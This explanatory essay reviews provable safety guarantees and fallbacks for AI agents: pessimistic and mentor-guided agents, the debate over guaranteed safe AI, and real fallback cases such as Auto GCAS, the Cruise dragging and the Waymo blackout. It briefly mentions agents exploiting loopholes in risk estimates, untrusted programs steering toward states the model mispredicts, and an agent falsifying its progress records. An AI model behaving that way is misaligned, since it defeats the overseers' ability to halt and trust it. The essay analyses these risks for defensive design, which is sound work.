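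With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate every probability exactly. For a richer world, Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to approximate the probabilities and to search for the most pessimistic plausible theory. Bengio sees this as an advantage because more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the exact values, making the system safer. Until the estimates are close, the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The theorem covers every possible action, even one an enemy picked, but only if the probabilities are exact.

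### Letting a mentor choose

A cautious agent also has trouble learning which actions are safe. Suppose one of two buttons brings steady rewards and the other causes a permanent catastrophe. If the agent has no information about which is which, it can't reliably find out safely by trial and error. A *mentor*, which is a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask, can provide this information. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor as a possible remedy for overcaution.

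*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealised agent of this kind, which does the following at each step:

1. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a share β of its belief, for example 95 per cent.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward under these models is highest. That reward is its pessimistic value.
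3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn under them.
4. If the mentor's figure is higher by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event (within a very broad class), the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time by its own choice is at least

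1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of a particular world model. This model is identical to the true one until the event happens, after which rewards are zero for ever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can favour the true model over this one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps it in mind throughout. Under this model, causing the event is worth nothing, so the agent prefers some other action, or asks the mentor if every action has a pessimistic value of zero.

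If the mentor would never cause a certain catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either, and nobody has to define that catastrophe or even think of it in advance. However, the theorem also applies to good events, so the agent probably won't produce a new cure if the mentor never would.

The agent needs to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million and the designers want a probability of 95 per cent, β must be at least 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the data raise the probability of the relevant models before the agent takes over.

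In the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But these results hold only in the limit and don't bound how many questions the agent asks along the way. The calculations are also intractable except for very simple sets of models.

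### How many questions the agent has to ask

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives finite bounds for a simpler setting with a limited number of states, actions and hypotheses. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent can therefore treat an action as safe if the advisor might take it. It acts on its own only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

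Let H be the planning horizon, roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter. The agent's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows at most as H^(3/4), so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as H grows. The number of delegations grows as H^(1/4), so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many. With 100 times as many hypotheses, both bounds are roughly 1,000 times as large.

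An agent in the real world may never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations and measure the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe over a run of T steps. They first prove that, without further assumptions, any agent that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some settings, even though the mentor is perfectly safe there.

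The construction divides situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, a wrong action never carries more than a 0.005 per cent risk of catastrophe. But the agent has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten, and if half its guesses are wrong, its chance of surviving the whole run is about 0.001 per cent.

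The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that advice carries over between similar situations, so that following the mentor's answer for a nearby situation adds little risk. The agent follows a learned policy when the situation resembles one it has asked about, and otherwise asks the mentor. As T grows, the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks both fall to zero.

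Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The table leaves out constant factors.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Questions in a million steps | Steps before only 1 in 100 needs a question |
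| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 930,000 | 10^404 |

These are upper bounds, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected before deployment could improve the bounds considerably, because their agent starts with none and learns only by asking. But when a situation takes dozens of numbers to describe, the theorem guarantees independence from human help only after an extremely long time.

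### Planning against the worst model without a mentor

*Infra-Bayesian* agents can act without asking a human. They average over the uncertainties to which they can assign probabilities and assume the worst about the rest. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working version and tested it on small problems.

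In one of them, the first arm of a bandit pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses new values for both probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm because its worst case is better, however often the first arm has paid out. The comparison somewhat favors this agent, because the Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. A Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the ranges would also have chosen the second arm.

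A second, more informative experiment has two arms. One gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, pulling the 0.7 arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a fixed estimate of that probability.

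| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst case protected the infra-Bayesian agent against a badly wrong estimate, but a Bayesian agent with a good estimate did just as well. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent settled on the worse arm and earned less than half of what the better arm would have yielded. It also had to try the arms to learn which was which. In mostly risky worlds, its median regret was about the loss from pulling the trapped arm once, a mistake that a mentor could have prevented.

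Both problems have two arms and no lasting state, so an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. Aryal and colleagues also report that regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their results show that the method can run on a computer, but provide little evidence about agents that plan over many steps.

### When the true theory is missing

All the Bayesian guarantees above require the true theory to be among those the system considers. Aryal and colleagues find this implausible in open-ended use, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, and no manageable list of theories could describe them all exactly. If the true theory is missing, p* is zero, no value of α satisfies the condition, and the proof of the harm bound no longer applies.

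One reply is to use a longer list, such as the set of all computable world models, which Cohen and Hutter point out is broad enough to make the assumption harmless. But a longer list spreads the prior more thinly. A common choice is to assign a prior of about 2^(−k) to a theory that takes k bits to write down. Even for a theory of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, δ = 0.05 would then require α below 4 × 10^(−32). The cautious set would include almost every theory that the data had not ruled out, and the bound would move back towards 1.

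Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, belief settles on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations. Being nearly correct in this sense doesn't bound harm, because a theory can predict ordinary days better than any other and still be wrong about rare disasters.

A harm bound would still hold if the cautious set contained some theory that never puts the harm of a proposed action below its true value, even if that theory were otherwise incomplete or wrong. Bengio and colleagues hope to work with such partial theories, much as people think cautiously about what could go wrong without explaining everything else. However, their existing proof doesn't guarantee that such a theory stays in the set, because the share-price argument works only for the theory that generates the data.

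The help-seeking theorems of Plaut and colleagues don't require a true world model, but they do assume that the agent knows a class of policies containing the mentor's and can measure exactly how similar two situations are. A person's way of doing a job may well be easier to describe than the world they do it in. But measuring similarity exactly amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

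The objection is therefore correct that all of these guarantees are conditional, but it doesn't settle whether a guardrail with an imperfect list would prevent much harm in practice.

### Time, attention and knowledge

Screening slows the system down because the guardrail must search for a pessimistic theory before every action. Asking a human mentor takes even longer. The theorems assume the environment pauses while the mentor decides, but traffic keeps moving, so a self-driving car also needs an automatic fallback that acts immediately.

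Questions use up human attention too. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and asks about one in a hundred. If each answer takes five minutes, one person would need more than eight hours a day to answer them all. None of the theorems allows for a mentor who gets tired and answers carelessly.

The mentors in these theorems choose actions themselves rather than approving requests. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous plan that they would never have come up with themselves. For example, someone who would never write a certain piece of malicious code might approve it after a quick look. The guarantees therefore do not apply to a system that asks people to approve its own proposals.

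Asking a mentor also helps little when the mentor knows no more than the agent. Plaut and colleagues bound only the risk the agent adds beyond the mentor's own, and suggest that where nobody can act with almost no risk, it may be better not to use the system. A chemist can tell a laboratory agent how to handle a familiar solvent, but can only guess or refuse to answer if the agent asks whether a molecule that nobody has ever made is safe to make.

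## The view that such certificates are empty or the restricted system useless

Sceptics think that most of the work worth giving to a capable AI system is like the question about the molecule that nobody has made, because no existing model covers it. If the credal set is wide enough to include the truth, some model in it predicts disaster for nearly every useful action, so the restriction forbids those actions. If the set is narrow enough to permit useful work, it probably leaves out something real, and the certificate then rests on a false assumption.

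Nobody disputes that a restriction can block acceptably safe actions. With 20 days of records, the dam's shield blocked five actions that were in fact well within the risk limit. People disagree about how much useful work a sound restriction would still allow.

### Telling dangerous code from safe code

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for the first half of the dilemma in an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. He used another commenter's example, the *zero-day*, a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's makers know about it. He argued that if the world model can't tell a program that exploits a zero-day from a harmless one, "we'd never be able to run any code". Being conservative therefore helps little, because the hard part is predicting the world at all.

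Suppose an agent submits 1,000 programs, and 700 of them can open a network connection. The engineers can show from their model that the other 300 are harmless, but any of the 700 might exploit an unknown flaw in the networking software. The upper probability of harm is then close to 1 for each of the 700, so a sound guardrail blocks them all, whether the risk limit is 5 per cent or 1 per cent. Removing the possibility of unknown flaws from the credal set would let every program run, but the bound would no longer cover that danger. To allow more programs while still covering it, the engineers need a model that better distinguishes harmless programs from dangerous ones. If they can show that 400 of the 700 use only a networking library with no such flaws, the guardrail can allow 700 programs in total instead of 300.

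Greenblatt expects that telling programs apart would take nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has. People would then have to build and understand a model about as capable as the system they distrust. He thinks this is very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. He also doubts, with less confidence, that anyone could prove much about a model that takes too much computing power to run on many inputs.

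Skalse replies that models can be partial, predicting only the variables that matter to the safety specification. Greenblatt answers that those variables can depend on anything. For example, he says that predicting only the lower-case text of scientific papers is just as hard as predicting text in general.

Each of them is right about some systems. A dam's water level depends on the weather, which depends on many other things, but a limit on how fast rain can fill the reservoir lets us bound the level without predicting the weather. There is no such limit on what a reader may do after receiving an email.

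For code, Greenblatt probably overestimates how intelligent the checker has to be. Finding a zero-day is hard, but a guardrail can require each program to come with a proof, which a simple checker can verify. Greenblatt accepts checks of this kind, such as making an AI system prove that its code has no side channels (unintended routes by which information leaks out). He asks whether a specially built world model could verify anything interesting that conventional tools can't.

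He also asked how a system that is conservative over a million models would ever do anything. Skalse answered with the example of a building picked at random on earth. Nobody can guess its floor plan, but almost every plausible plan includes a door and a roof. This is a good reply because a worst-case bound depends on whether the models' predictions of harm agree, not on how many models there are. His other example, that the stock market will grow on average, is weaker. Most people would give that a high probability, but a worst-case bound also has to cover the models in which the market falls.

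Skalse uses chess to show that a model can be much simpler than the system it helps to check. Learning the rules is far easier than learning to play well. With a model of the rules, a verifier could in principle prove that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. The verifier doesn't need to model how the opponent thinks, because it can account for every legal move. Human testers might miss the one strategy that beats the program.

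If the model of the rules is learned, statistical methods can put an upper bound on the share of positions it gets wrong. But Skalse acknowledges that an untrusted program may steer towards exactly those positions. He suggests comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and shutting the program down or moving to a safe mode at the first contradiction. This is easy in chess, where stopping only means forfeiting the game.

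### Closed domains and open ones

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that using a world model only replaces the problem of showing directly that the AI system is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time working out what could go wrong.

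Moving the problem can still be progress if the new problem is easier. For the car, instead of showing that the network drives safely, an engineer can measure whether the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² of deceleration. For an agent that writes emails, the new problem is to establish how any reader might respond, which is also hard.

He also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This limit matters less for a switching rule or an action envelope, because their bounds already assume the worst possible policy.

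In a comment collected in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of guaranteed safe AI defend its feasibility by pointing to well-understood, closed domains, which exclude natural language, but defend its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He grants that different people often make the two arguments. He calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can avoid being vacuous, and he wants a demonstration project rather than more papers.

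Ammann answers the doubt about overapproximation by arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, someone can be right that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing what it will be. That is true, but the bound's usefulness depends on where harm begins. A bound of 50 degrees rules out failure in a machine that fails at 60 degrees, but not in one that fails at 40.

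Her practical example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was hard to model, but adding three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that this approximation had no certified limit on its error. The robot shows that a rough model can support good performance, which is easier than supporting a worst-case bound. Rare errors matter most for safety, but in table tennis a rare error only loses the robot a point.

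Hatfield-Dodds favours monitoring a system while it runs, but says this would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. The advocates can reasonably answer that their guarantee assumes the world model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. Monitoring helps only if those signs appear while the system can still recover.

Ammann concedes much of the objection about scope. She thinks the approach suits domains with a solid scientific basis and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet the systems she hopes to contain include ones that might model and exploit human psychology. Another critic asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of that psychology, and what fraction of valuable work would remain if such systems were given only tasks with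 formally checkable answers.

Ammann argues that this work is important because secure infrastructure would make it harder for both people and rogue AI systems to cause large-scale havoc, and because many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage. This is a good reason to do the work, but a verified grid controller doesn't bound the harm an unrestricted agent may do elsewhere.

### Proofs about symbols and claims about the world

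Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* starts from the fact that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Before NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to check the onboard software for internal faults. But they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a broken transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

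Dickson applies the same argument to biology, where Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesis machines with a proof that they can't make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A Google team spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need about a million times as much.

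Ammann replies that one could show a virus can't infect people without simulating a body. It would be enough to check every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair lets the virus in. This check would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, and she accepts that the full scheme is beyond current abilities.

The reply shows that a complete simulation is unnecessary, but it changes what the certificate covers. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* also mentions DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Such DNA could do harm without a viral protein to let it into the cell. The check would usefully bound the risk of infection by that virus, but not the risk from every use of the machine.

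Dickson is less fair when he assumes that most advocates want to guarantee a failure rate of zero, since Dalrymple and colleagues also accept upper bounds on the probability of a violation. Dickson concedes that proofs about rough approximations may be possible over short periods, and short periods can be enough for a machine with a verified fallback.

He expects AI to help with writing proofs but not, until it is too late, with the harder job of modelling the world. He reckons that experts have already spent millions of hours on these models, so even many more workers of human ability might not transform the field. AI has since improved quickly at writing proofs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that success rates in automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in one year. AI systems generating formally verified code succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts in the programming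 language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. These results weaken the case that proofs will remain too laborious, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can produce sound models of people or cells.

Dickson's last objection is that customers can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, which needs trustworthy hardware. ARIA's current thesis, also by Ammann, lists the problem among its open challenges.

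### Which kinds of work the replies cover

The replies largely succeed for physical control. A car's certificate needs a lower limit on braking, and a dam's needs an upper limit on inflow. Engineers can measure both, and neither requires an exact forecast. The car may drive slowly and the dam may waste water, but each is still useful under an informative bound.

Worst-case bounds on harm are less informative for persuasion than for chess. A verifier can allow for everything a chess opponent might do because the rules forbid most actions. An equally cautious model of a reader has to include someone who acts on a message in the worst possible way, so the upper probability of harm is close to 1 for almost any message of substance. A bound that high is uninformative, so knowing that the model may be inexact doesn't help.

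Much research advice has the same problem and a second one. It is often useful because it leads people to try something whose effects nobody knows, and a sound credal set has to allow for bad ones. Partial models can help with narrower tasks, such as scheduling a clinical trial.

General software work falls in between. A proof can exclude whole classes of faults, which partly answers Greenblatt's worry about running code. But when someone asks an agent to improve a shop's checkout page, usually nobody has formally specified what the page must never do to customers, so a program can satisfy every specified property and still charge them twice.

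### ARIA's change of course

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to demonstrate valuable AI applications under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a *gatekeeper*, a component that verifies each output before releasing it. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It has moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools for formal modelling and verification, and its applications start with cybersecurity.

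Dalrymple explained the move away from specialised models in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged".

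The stated reasons for this are fast AI progress and poor prospects for agreement, not a failed attempt to build a sound world model, so sceptics can't fairly claim it as a defeat for the theory. But ARIA has turned first to an area where its critics already accept that verification works. A program is a formal object, so a model can match it more closely than it could match a city or a patient. An earlier American defence programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter.

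A verified firewall would meet part of Hatfield-Dodds's demand by showing that AI can make such proofs easy enough to produce for wider use. It would not show that anyone can bound what a capable agent does in an open environment. Later applications may provide better evidence. The thesis still includes physical systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller work together under one certificate.

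### The cruxes

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a safe fallback exists. A car can brake, and a chess program can stop playing. If an agent that trades, writes to people or runs code has no such fallback, checking it over short periods achieves little, and a monitor may discover an error too late for anyone to correct it.

The disagreement also depends on how much capability the restrictions remove. Sceptics expect a sound restriction to leave little beyond what conventional tools can already check. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicitly written, verified software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. Advocates expect enough valuable work to remain in areas such as energy and logistics. Both sides should be able to test their expectations by measuring how well restricted systems perform.

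Finally, the disagreement depends on whether the enforced limits are sound. Even a correct proof about the permitted actions gives no protection if the system can act outside them or if the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed.

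## Whether a safe fallback exists in open environments

Since 2014, the F-16 fighter has carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a fallback that overrides the human pilot. It works the same way whether the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious, much as the Simplex architecture works the same way for any unverified network.

### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts an aircraft's path from navigation data and a model of the aircraft's performance, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts at the last instant when it can still prevent a crash, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

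A simplified calculation shows how late that instant can be. At constant speed v, in a dive at an angle γ below the horizontal, pulling up at n times gravity (g) costs a height of

(v²/g) × ln( (n − cos γ) / (n − 1) ).

The aircraft, pulling out of a 60-degree dive at 460 miles an hour with a load factor of n = 5, loses about 510 metres and levels out in just over five seconds. If it first needs a second to roll its wings level, it loses another 180 metres. The recoverable region for this dive therefore begins about 690 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the model.

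The late trigger keeps the system out of the pilot's way. Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, and a system that interrupted them at a comfortable height would be a nuisance in training and dangerous in combat. One design rule listed by the US Air Force's Air Combat Command is that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". Waiting also makes an intervention easier to justify, because if the data are right, the alternative at that moment is a crash.

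Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called on him three times to recover. At the third call, the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the current totals may be higher. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent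 nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. But the 98 per cent figure comes from a developer, and a count of saves doesn't show how often the system failed or pulled up needlessly.

This fallback exists because its task is unusually simple. The ground is mapped and does not move. The manoeuvre lasts seconds, which leaves little time for anything else to change, and the aircraft can produce much more lift than its weight. The air above is usually empty, so even a needless pull-up seldom does harm. The guarantee is narrow for the same reason, and avoiding other aircraft takes a separate system.

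### A car that moved when it should have stayed put

Cruise, a robotaxi company, gave its cars two fallbacks for use after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using the investigation that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit the woman and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. A twentieth of a second after that, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped early only because her trapped body made a wheel slip, which the software treated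 as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. Cruise's software had classified the impact as a side collision, for which pulling over was the normal response. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the system was wrong about where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the usual sense. The fallback relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

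Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving. He also points out that the car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", which requires only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash, not proof that the remaining risk is minimal.

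False data can also set off a protective action when nothing is wrong. In October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when its flight computers twice pitched the nose down, injuring more than a hundred people. The aircraft's flight-envelope protection lowers the nose when the angle between wing and airflow suggests an approaching stall. Australian investigators found that one of the three units measuring this angle had sent false spikes. The computers could filter out a single spike, but two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get through. The designers had assumed that the filter would catch bad readings and had not foreseen this pattern. Unlike a needless pull-up in an F-16, this manoeuvre was itself dangerous because it threw unbelted people against the ceiling.

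### Hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

Cruise responded with a software update that would have kept the car stationary. Two years later, another company's cars caused trouble in the same city by remaining stationary.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours went well, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed the usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

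The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. (Many cars stopped more than once, though some accounts give this figure as the number of cars.) Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the blackout.

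Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The weak point was Waymo's capacity to answer the requests. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reported from a city hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants.

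Suppose, for illustration, that all 829 cars are out at once, all 70 assistants are on duty and each answer takes a minute of an assistant's time. The assistants can then give 70 answers a minute. If each car drives for Z minutes between requests, and the assistants are fully busy, the average time to get an answer is

829/70 − Z, or about 11.8 − Z minutes.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Average time to get an answer | Cars standing still |
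| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | about 1 minute | 27 |
| 15 | about 1 minute | 52 |
| 10 | 1.8 minutes | 129 |
| 5 | 6.8 minutes | 479 |

Doubling the requests from one every 30 minutes to one every 15 barely affects the wait, but tripling that rate to one every five minutes stops more than half the fleet. Small outages give little warning of this, because long waits begin only when the assistants have no spare time. Planners who treat the cars' requests as independent will also miss the problem, because a blackout makes all the cars uncertain at once.

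The real jam may have been worse than such a calculation suggests. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He also raises the possibility that wireless communication could fail completely, in which case adding assistants would not help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

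Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue by using the fallback less. The cars now make more decisions at dark intersections without sending a request, but waiting in the middle of one is no safer than before.

Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. A car in front of an ambulance should move, but one that has lost track of a pedestrian should stay still. No single resting state is safe in both situations, so the fallback needs perception reliable enough to tell them apart.

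### What a fallback needs

The cases suggest four conditions for a safe fallback.

- The system can wait somewhere without doing harm until someone resolves the problem.
- The fallback has enough authority to reach that state, and to stay there, against the worst disturbance that the credal set allows.
- The data that trigger and guide the fallback remain trustworthy when the advanced controller is wrong.
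- All this still holds when many units fall back at once.

As with the insulin pump, the waiting state has to stay safe for longer than help takes to arrive. A robotaxi parked in a side street may be able to wait safely for hours, but one stopped at an intersection is safe only until an ambulance needs to get past. Help also takes longer to arrive when more cars are waiting for it. In an open environment, both the safe waiting time and the time until help arrives depend on people and machines that the engineers don't control.

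### Stopping a database migration halfway

A program can stop immediately, but halting it isn't a perfect fallback if that leaves a task half done. Suppose an agent is converting a shop's ten million customer records to a new format at 5,000 records a second. The job takes about 33 minutes, and halting the agent during that time would leave only some of the records converted.

If the agent does all of it in one database transaction, the database can cancel the whole job when the agent stops. But an open transaction may lock the records against other users, so the shop might be unable to take orders until the cancellation finishes. In some databases, cancelling can take as long as the work already done. If the agent instead switches the shop to the new format first and copies the old records afterwards, it has no safe state to wait in partway through either, because a halt after ten minutes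 leaves seven million customers without an address.

Engineers can create a safe fallback by changing the order of the work. The agent adds the new format beside the old one and makes the shop write every change to both. It then copies the old records in batches of 5,000, checks the result, and switches the shop to reading the new format. It deletes the old records only after a trial period. Until the deletion, a supervisor can halt the agent between any two steps and the shop will keep working. A halt wastes at most about a second of copying. The deletion needs separate approval or a backup of the old records.

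A safe fallback also requires that the supervisor be able to end the agent's database session and release its locks without the agent's cooperation. The supervisor needs a record of progress that the agent cannot alter, because a false entry that all records were copied could lead to the deletion of the only good copy. If a flaw in the underlying model makes the supervisor halt 500 such agents at once, their unfinished transactions may all compete for the same database server.

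For this job, the fallback exists because someone designed the task around it. Companies choose how to divide up much of the work they give to agents, and they can often make each step end in a state that is safe to leave alone. Sceptics are right, however, that an arbitrary program has no general way to stop safely.

### When people depend on the system

An AI system is harder to halt safely when people's safety depends on its service. Suppose a system answers a city's ambulance calls and sends out the vehicles. If it halts, 20 human dispatchers take over, and each can handle 12 calls an hour, or 240 in total. That is enough at night, when 150 calls come in each hour. At busy times there are 600, so 360 callers an hour get no answer.

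The recoverable region depends on the number of calls and on how many trained people are on duty. The city could keep more dispatchers, but they also need practice. If they answer no calls for three years, the figure of 12 an hour will probably be too high. Smith cites an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation, which recommended in 2024 that planners study how a loss of skills or labour would affect evacuations and other emergencies.

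For an AI system that dispatches ambulances, a simple program may be a better fallback than a team of people. It could send the nearest free ambulance to every caller, without predicting demand or judging urgency. Some patients would wait longer than under the AI system, but the program can handle 600 calls an hour as easily as 150. Engineers could test it thoroughly if callers can give their location in a form it can read. It must also run without the AI system's servers, maps and list of free vehicles, or one fault could disable both.

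Fallbacks can also fail when many places use the same model. If ten neighbouring cities rent the same system and its developer withdraws it after finding a serious flaw, all ten must switch to their fallbacks on the same day. A plan to borrow dispatchers from the next city would work if only one city lost the system, but not when the next city has lost it too.

### Evidence that would settle the question

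Operating experience alone is weak evidence about rare failures of a fallback. Cruise estimated that its fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The October crash was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving, according to the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator. At 95 per cent confidence, one such event in five million miles is compatible with a rate as high as one in about a million miles. Cruise therefore had to base its estimate on simulations and a review of past driving data.

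Developers can learn more by provoking failures. They can halt the system at random moments and at the moments they expect to be worst, then leave it alone for as long as help might take to arrive. They can also feed the monitor false readings to see whether the fallback acts when it shouldn't. This test matters most where the protective action is itself dangerous. Developers should report needless activations as well as the cases where the fallback prevented harm.

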